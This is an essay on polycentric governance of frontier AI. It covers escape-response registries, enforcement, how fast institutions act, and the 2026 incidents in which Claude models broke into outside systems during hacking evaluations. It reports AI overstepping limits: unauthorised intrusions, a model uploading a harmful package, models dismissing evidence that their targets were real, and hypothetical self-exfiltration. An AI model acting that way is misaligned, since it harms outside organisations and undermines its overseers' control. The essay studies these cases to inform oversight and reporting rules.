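One of Mengesha's scenarios is a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but cannot improve itself further. A cloud company might plan to shut down any account running the copy as soon as the developer confirms the escape, while the developer plans to investigate for a week before telling anyone. Each plan might look reasonable on its own, but a reviewer who read both would see the delay before an escape happened.

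A company with a good plan could receive lighter regulation, access to public computing power or the right to bid for government contracts. Companies might also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act once their threshold was met.

Mengesha supports the idea with Ostrom's discussion of precommitment (a promise made before the temptation to break it arises) in *Governing the Commons* and with her later work on polycentric governance. Because a global agreement is unrealistic for now, registries could begin within one country or industry, among a group of labs, or between two governments such as the American and British. Compatible procedures would let the registries join up later. A basic version needs only some scenarios, willing participants, a reviewer and regular exercises, so a government could try it without waiting for others.

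Enforcement is harder. In Ostrom's laboratory games, talking helped partly because the players could see the group's total after each round. Participants in a registry would know what the others had promised, but often only the developer would know whether its own threshold had been met. In those cases, the authority could not tell when a company should lose its bond. Mengesha also warns that companies may file plans they cannot or will not carry out, and that interest groups may capture the choice of scenarios.

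Mengesha cites experiments in which people had to pool money to avoid a climate catastrophe. Cooperation collapsed when they did not know how much money would be enough. A registry would reduce uncertainty about what others will do, but not about where the danger begins. It would therefore help most clearly in responding to a crisis, and the case that it would make companies more cautious beforehand is weaker.

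Chatham House (2026), a British research institute, is even more pessimistic about global coordination. It recommends that states and companies prepare for an AI crisis and plan how to use its aftermath to advance coordination. This is compatible with Mengesha's proposal, but Mengesha is less willing to rely on learning from disasters, because AI incidents could be too severe and leave too little time to respond.

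### The eight principles applied to AI

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, applies Ostrom's design principles to resources that communities might share, such as data, computing power and models. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, applies them mainly within companies that use AI agents, as rules that can make cooperation worthwhile for both people and software. Protecting the public from a dangerous model is a different task because safety is closer to a public good. A developer that delays a release to run more tests bears the cost, while its competitors share the benefit. Monitoring and conflict resolution are the principles that transfer best to this task, while those of self-government transfer least well.

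Ostrom's principle of clear boundaries applies partly to AI. The people who benefit from safety are not a bounded group, but a regulator can identify the few companies that train frontier models. Ho and colleagues expected the boundary around these companies to need frequent updating, because models that were at the frontier a year earlier were already outdated and widely available.

The principle of fit calls for matching rules to local conditions and benefits to contributions. Matching rules to local conditions makes sense for how people use AI. Komaitis gives the example of a researcher in Nairobi who notices risks in a language or a public service that an evaluator in Silicon Valley would miss. Matching benefits to contributions is much harder, because the costs of safety fall on a few companies while the benefits are spread across the world. This difficulty is a significant loss because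 matching benefits to contributions had one of the best records in the review by Cox and colleagues.

Ostrom's principles of collective choice and the right to organise are based on the assumption that the people who make the rules also live with the results. Fishers who set a bad catch limit lose their own fish. If AI developers take the place of the fishers, these principles amount to self-regulation, and most of the people at risk have no say. Legislatures can represent the public, but that is ordinary government and draws little on Ostrom's ideas. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025) adds that broad cooperation must not make the leading developers and states less accountable.

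Monitoring is even more important for AI than for irrigation. Farmers can see how much water is in a canal, but outsiders can observe little about a frontier model because much of the evidence is on its developer's computers. Garrido-Merchán rates the monitoring of models and computing power as relatively well developed, partly because computing power is easy to measure. However, on a transparency index, developers scored worst for the data, labour and computing power behind their models. In Ostrom's cases, the best monitors answered to the users, who would suffer if the resource failed. For AI safety, monitors would have to answer to the public and would need a legal right to see the evidence.

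Garrido-Merchán, in a qualitative assessment, rates graduated sanctions among the least developed features of shared AI projects. A group that trains a model together can often do little except expel a member that breaks the rules. Small initial penalties would suit late incident reports or incomplete documentation, but they are no use against a first offence that does irreversible harm. Voluntary pledges may lack penalties altogether. In November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed a "Paris Call" promising shutdown mechanisms. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thought the pledge lacked enforcement power.

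Ostrom's principle of conflict resolution is easy to apply to AI within a country. If a developer and an evaluator disagree about whether a test reveals a dangerous ability, a technical panel could decide quickly. A panel could resolve disputes between rival powers only if they accepted its authority.

That difficulty also affects nesting. Garrido-Merchán finds nesting in open-source software, where individual projects belong to foundations that work with wider standards bodies. Companies' safety policies can similarly operate within national law, but there is little above the United States and China for them to nest within. The April 2025 article's main recommendation nevertheless depends on nesting.

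Tests of AI models are one part of AI safety that does resemble a commons. Copying a test does not use it up, but as Garrido-Merchán notes, the test becomes unreliable once developers train models on its questions. Somebody must therefore decide who may see the questions, who maintains them and when to replace them. AI safety institutes could apply most of Ostrom's principles to a shared collection of tests, since every institute would lose if the questions leaked.

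### Who would do what

Supporters of agencies and supporters of networks both want common standards and leave room for independent evaluators. They differ most over whether an international body should check what states and companies do. Licensing has received the least attention. Ho and colleagues mention licences only as one way to make developers follow international standards. The table's network entry for licensing is an inference from Komaitis's view that countries should decide for themselves how to use AI.

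| Function | Supporters of an agency | Supporters of a network |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | International: one organisation sets them and helps states adopt them | International: several bodies develop compatible standards |
| Testing | Company: developers test, and independent evaluators or international auditors check | National or regional: institutes test with comparable methods |
| Incident reporting | International: one standardised database | National or sectoral: institutes investigate and share reports across borders |
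| Licensing | International: a central body certifies or licenses | National: each government decides |
| Verification | International: a central body monitors compliance, possibly with inspections | National: institutes check and reproduce one another's results |

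## Is dispersed oversight too slow for frontier AI? The argument and the record of 2025 and 2026

Agencies and networks both take time to build, and there may not be much time in the case of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The objection from speed combines three worries. Learning by trial and error fails if a single error is irreversible. Rules that cover most developers are not enough if one unchecked developer could cause a catastrophe. And many separate authorities may not agree on anything before the technology has changed. People who raise these points mostly argue for a treaty, a national regulator or slower development, and do not name polycentric governance as their target.

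### When one mistake is too many

Ostrom's fishers and farmers could survive their mistakes, but this may not hold for AI. Mengesha, who supports polycentric governance, concedes that greater potential harm and shorter response times make learning by doing "undesirable or infeasible". The regimes for nuclear safety, pandemics and cybersecurity built trust and compatible procedures over decades, often after a disaster showed the need. AI governance would have to develop them before a disaster, while experts still disagree about what could go wrong.

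Mengesha replies that imperfect coordination now is better than perfect coordination later, particularly where institutions have to learn. Mengesha's example is the International Health Regulations, which require countries to report dangerous outbreaks. Countries' ability to carry out the regulations still lags behind their formal promises, so a late start on AI would be harmful even if governments agreed on everything.

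The reply is in tension with the concession. An early start is valuable because institutions improve with practice, but Mengesha thinks AI may not allow practice on real disasters. Rehearsals, like those in the proposed Scenario Response Registry, offer practice without a disaster, but they prepare people only for failures that somebody has imagined. After its models broke into real computer systems in 2026, Anthropic admitted that it had never tested them on the kind of muddled exercise that led to the break-ins.

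An early arrangement can also get in the way of a better one, because groups tend to defend what they already have, a tendency McGinnis calls incremental bias. Still, the objection applies to any institution that has to learn from experience, and a new central agency would have no more experience of a runaway model than anyone else. Its advantage would have to be the power to stop risky work in advance.

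### One developer outside the rules

Mengesha also reports a "common objection" that partial approaches are irrelevant without wide participation, but does not say who holds it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, holds a similar view. In November 2025 it published a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and track chips to verify the limits. Such a treaty makes sense only if a few developers outside the rules could undo the restraint of the rest.

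Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) makes a milder version of the point. A company can put safety before speed in its own decisions, but preventing a race to the bottom takes coordination between industry and government that outsiders can verify. Anthropic wants a mechanism for this as soon as possible but does not call for a single body to run it.

Under companies' own policies, one developer's weak safeguards can lead others to relax theirs. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's proposals allow a developer to lower its required safeguards if a competitor passes a dangerous capability threshold without them. According to the Californian broadcaster KQED, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain red lines.

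Mengesha answers that lasting regimes often start small and grow through overlapping coalitions, and that even a few participants gain from knowing how the others will respond. This argument is convincing for crisis response. If two cloud companies and one lab agree on how to shut down an escaped model, they are better off whether or not a fourth company joins. The argument is much less convincing for preventing anyone from building a dangerous model, because success then depends most on the least careful developer.

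Another reply is that full coverage is unavailable. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper on preparing for a crisis, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) judge binding coordination on many aspects of AI "close to impossible" under present conditions. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home, so it has no incentive to constrain them by treaty. China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and training processes.

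Their argument does not show that partial coverage is enough, because partial coverage may be the best available option and still be inadequate. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's authors accept that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist.

### How long the institutions took

Wilkinson and colleagues also say that international institutions in general lack the speed and technical capacity to keep up with AI. The same objection can be raised against a system of many authorities, and the record of 2025 and 2026 is uneven on whether such a system can keep up.

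| Body | Steps | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Shelved one model in September 2026 and released a later one in November | 1 to 2 months |
| White House | Ordered a voluntary review of frontier models in June 2026 and set it up by August | About 2 months |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Governments announced it in May 2024 and its members first met in November | 6 months |
| United Nations | Members agreed to create a scientific panel in September 2024 and established it in August 2025 | 11 months |
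| California | The governor vetoed a first safety bill in September 2024 and a narrower law took effect in January 2026 | 15 months |
| ISO and IEC, which publish technical standards | Wrote their guidance on managing AI risk, published in 2023 | 4 to 5 years |
| European Union | The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could enforce its rules on frontier models from August 2026 | 5 years 4 months |

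The quickest steps were voluntary. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in September 2026 that the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A regulator would have struggled to act so fast. But no law required OpenAI to hold the model back, and the decision covered only its release. A model can also do harm while it is still inside the company, as happened at OpenAI that summer.

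The White House review is also voluntary. *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* traces it to an executive order of 2 June (Coleman, 2026). The network of institutes cannot compel anyone to cooperate, and Wilkinson and colleagues say the UN panel has much the same limit, because the UN generally cannot override governments on technology.

Binding rules took longer, but a single state can pass them fairly quickly, as California did with SB 53. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report certain incidents. New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* sees an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks across American states and internationally, even though the federal government has opposed state regulation. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this approach as a starting point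 because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. Legislators do not have to rewrite the law for every new model if it holds companies to their own published commitments, but this also lets companies choose what they commit to.

Some politicians would prefer one national regulator. Ro Khanna, a California congressman who opposed the bill that the governor vetoed, told the San Francisco news site Mission Local that it was better to regulate at the federal level. Congress has not done so. *The strongest AI bills yet*, which the newsletter Transformer published in December 2026, describes three major proposals: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with some power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so several authorities would remain even if one passed.

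The United States and China have only begun to talk about AI. After a summit in September 2026, the American government announced a dialogue and a channel for discussing incidents, according to Axios. The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. The US Treasury Secretary said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included the agreement.

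### Set against the forecasts

Whether these delays are too long depends on how fast AI improves. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive sharply earlier. The update's forecasters all thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

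On that schedule, several safeguards would come too late. Illinois will not require independent audits until 1 January 2028. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, which would be mid-2028 even if Congress passed it in January 2027. A new international standard begun now would appear around 2031 if it took as long as the last one.

The forecast is based mainly on an estimate of how much AI already speeds up research at one lab, and it could be wrong by years. But even if AI able to replace the best researchers did not arrive until 2030, a standard begun today would not be ready by then.

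A central agency would probably miss it as well. The IAEA, the usual model, opened in 1957, more than three years after President Eisenhower proposed it, and the Kyoto climate treaty took even longer to enter into force. The forecast therefore strengthens the case against slow institutions, whether central or dispersed, and for relying on what existing authorities can do now, provided they have some power over developers.

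Governments can move much faster after a disaster. Five months after the Chernobyl accident of 1986, they adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. Wilkinson and colleagues studied past crises and concluded that such responses work best when institutions, experts and monitoring already exist. They recommend drafting treaty texts in advance and giving AI safety institutes formal duties in a crisis, beyond advising and monitoring. A polycentric system could supply much of this and so prepare the way for a stronger central agreement. However, this plan fails if the world cannot recover from the first crisis.

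### The break-ins during tests of Claude

A series of incidents in 2026 tests the argument in more detail. Several of Anthropic's Claude models broke into the systems of outside organisations during evaluations of the models' hacking ability. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with the company that built the tests had left the models online.

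Nobody at either company noticed at the time, and the discovery began with a different attack. On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems. The company had detected and stopped the intrusion on its own. Five days later OpenAI revealed that its models had carried out the attack during an internal test, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) recount in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*.

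Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that on 23 July the company began to search 141,006 of its own test runs and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. By the next day it had identified three break-ins, the earliest from April. On 27 July it notified its testing partner and two of the affected organisations, but it could not at first reach the third. Neither of the two organisations had noticed the break-ins. The company published its account on 30 July.

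The search missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found it in August while gathering records for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and disclosed it on 9 September. Anthropic therefore took about three months to detect the April incident and about seven to detect the January one. After learning of the first three incidents, it took three days to start telling those affected and six to tell the public.

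One outside defence was much faster. A public software repository automatically removed a harmful package about an hour after one of the models uploaded it. By then 15 real systems had downloaded and run it, and Anthropic still did not learn of the break-in until its July review.

### Which deadlines would have applied

METR (2026) sets out the reporting rules in the three states and in the EU's Code of Practice. Anthropic has signed the Code, which is a detailed guide to complying with the AI Act. The third column below counts from 24 July, when Anthropic identified the first three incidents.

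| Rules | Time to report | Deadline | Force at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days | 8 August | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | 27 July | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours | 27 July | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 29 July | Expected of signatories, but not enforceable until 2 August |

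All three states shorten the limit to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but nothing suggests that these incidents did.

California's deadline probably never applied. The three state laws define a reportable "critical safety incident" in the same way. Arnold and Llerena, writing about the OpenAI case, explain that three of the four categories require actual harm, from bodily injury up to mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A California official told a legislative hearing in August that the OpenAI attack did not meet the threshold, and Mission Local reports that the law did not cover the Anthropic incidents either.

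The fourth category is also circular, because a developer has to work out whether its model was deceptive before it knows whether it must report. The government has little chance to check. In July, Anthropic thought the incidents in its own case were closer to an operational failure than to a problem with the models' aims and judgement. By September, it had concluded that the models were reckless and had explained away evidence that the systems they attacked were real. Arnold and Llerena sensibly suggest a brief notice at first and a fuller report later.

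The EU deadline is harder to assess. The fifth day fell on 29 July, one day before Anthropic published its account and four days before the Commission's AI Office gained enforcement powers. Anthropic's July post lists the organisations it told, none of which is a public authority. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that it is uncertain whether the Act covers such incidents. One difficulty is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they reach the market, and these break-ins happened during tests of the kind Anthropic runs before a release.

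### Who filled the gap

Information spread quickly between companies. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and by 31 August it had added live monitoring and asked its testing partners to follow common rules on isolating tests and setting limits for models. No authority had ordered these steps. They are a good example of the mutual adjustment that the Ostroms described, and of the gap-filling that participants in the 2020 debate asked observers to look for.

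OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May, according to Mission Local. If OpenAI had told other labs then, Anthropic could have checked its tests up to two months sooner. A duty to report such warning signs might have achieved this, whether a state, a federal agency or an international body enforced it.

Each company under investigation set the terms of the outside investigators' access. OpenAI limited METR and a second research group, Redwood Research, to 18 days of activity, and both groups agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. Anthropic later gave METR wider access, including to employees, for an initial eight weeks.

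The AI Office had more formal power. It sent AI companies its first requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). According to Bot Mutiny's summary of press reporting, *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), the office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient. In September a Commission spokesman said that the EU could restrict or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) writes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that this threat was new in connection with specific incidents. The strongest evidence in the episode for having several authorities is that a European regulator could demand answers from American companies when California's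 reporting law did not apply.

Involving more organisations also created more opportunities for error. The internet connection resulted from a misunderstanding between a developer and an outside evaluator. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Claude had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's own tests, for which the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. Independent testing is central to most proposals for dispersed oversight, but in these cases it was a source of risk.

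The three state laws offered less protection than their number suggests because New York and Illinois adopted California's definition. That made all three more likely to fail at once, which a decentralised system is supposed to prevent. Arnold and Llerena add that some state laws restrict officials from sharing what they learn about companies' internal use of AI, which makes it harder for the federal government to act on a warning.

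California has started to respond. In August OpenAI asked the state for more regulation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). On 18 September, 59 days after OpenAI's disclosure, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop safety regulations (Kuang, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). Two months later he announced the next steps towards mandatory standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Unless the states also change their shared definition, probably none of them would require a repeat of the Claude incidents to be reported.
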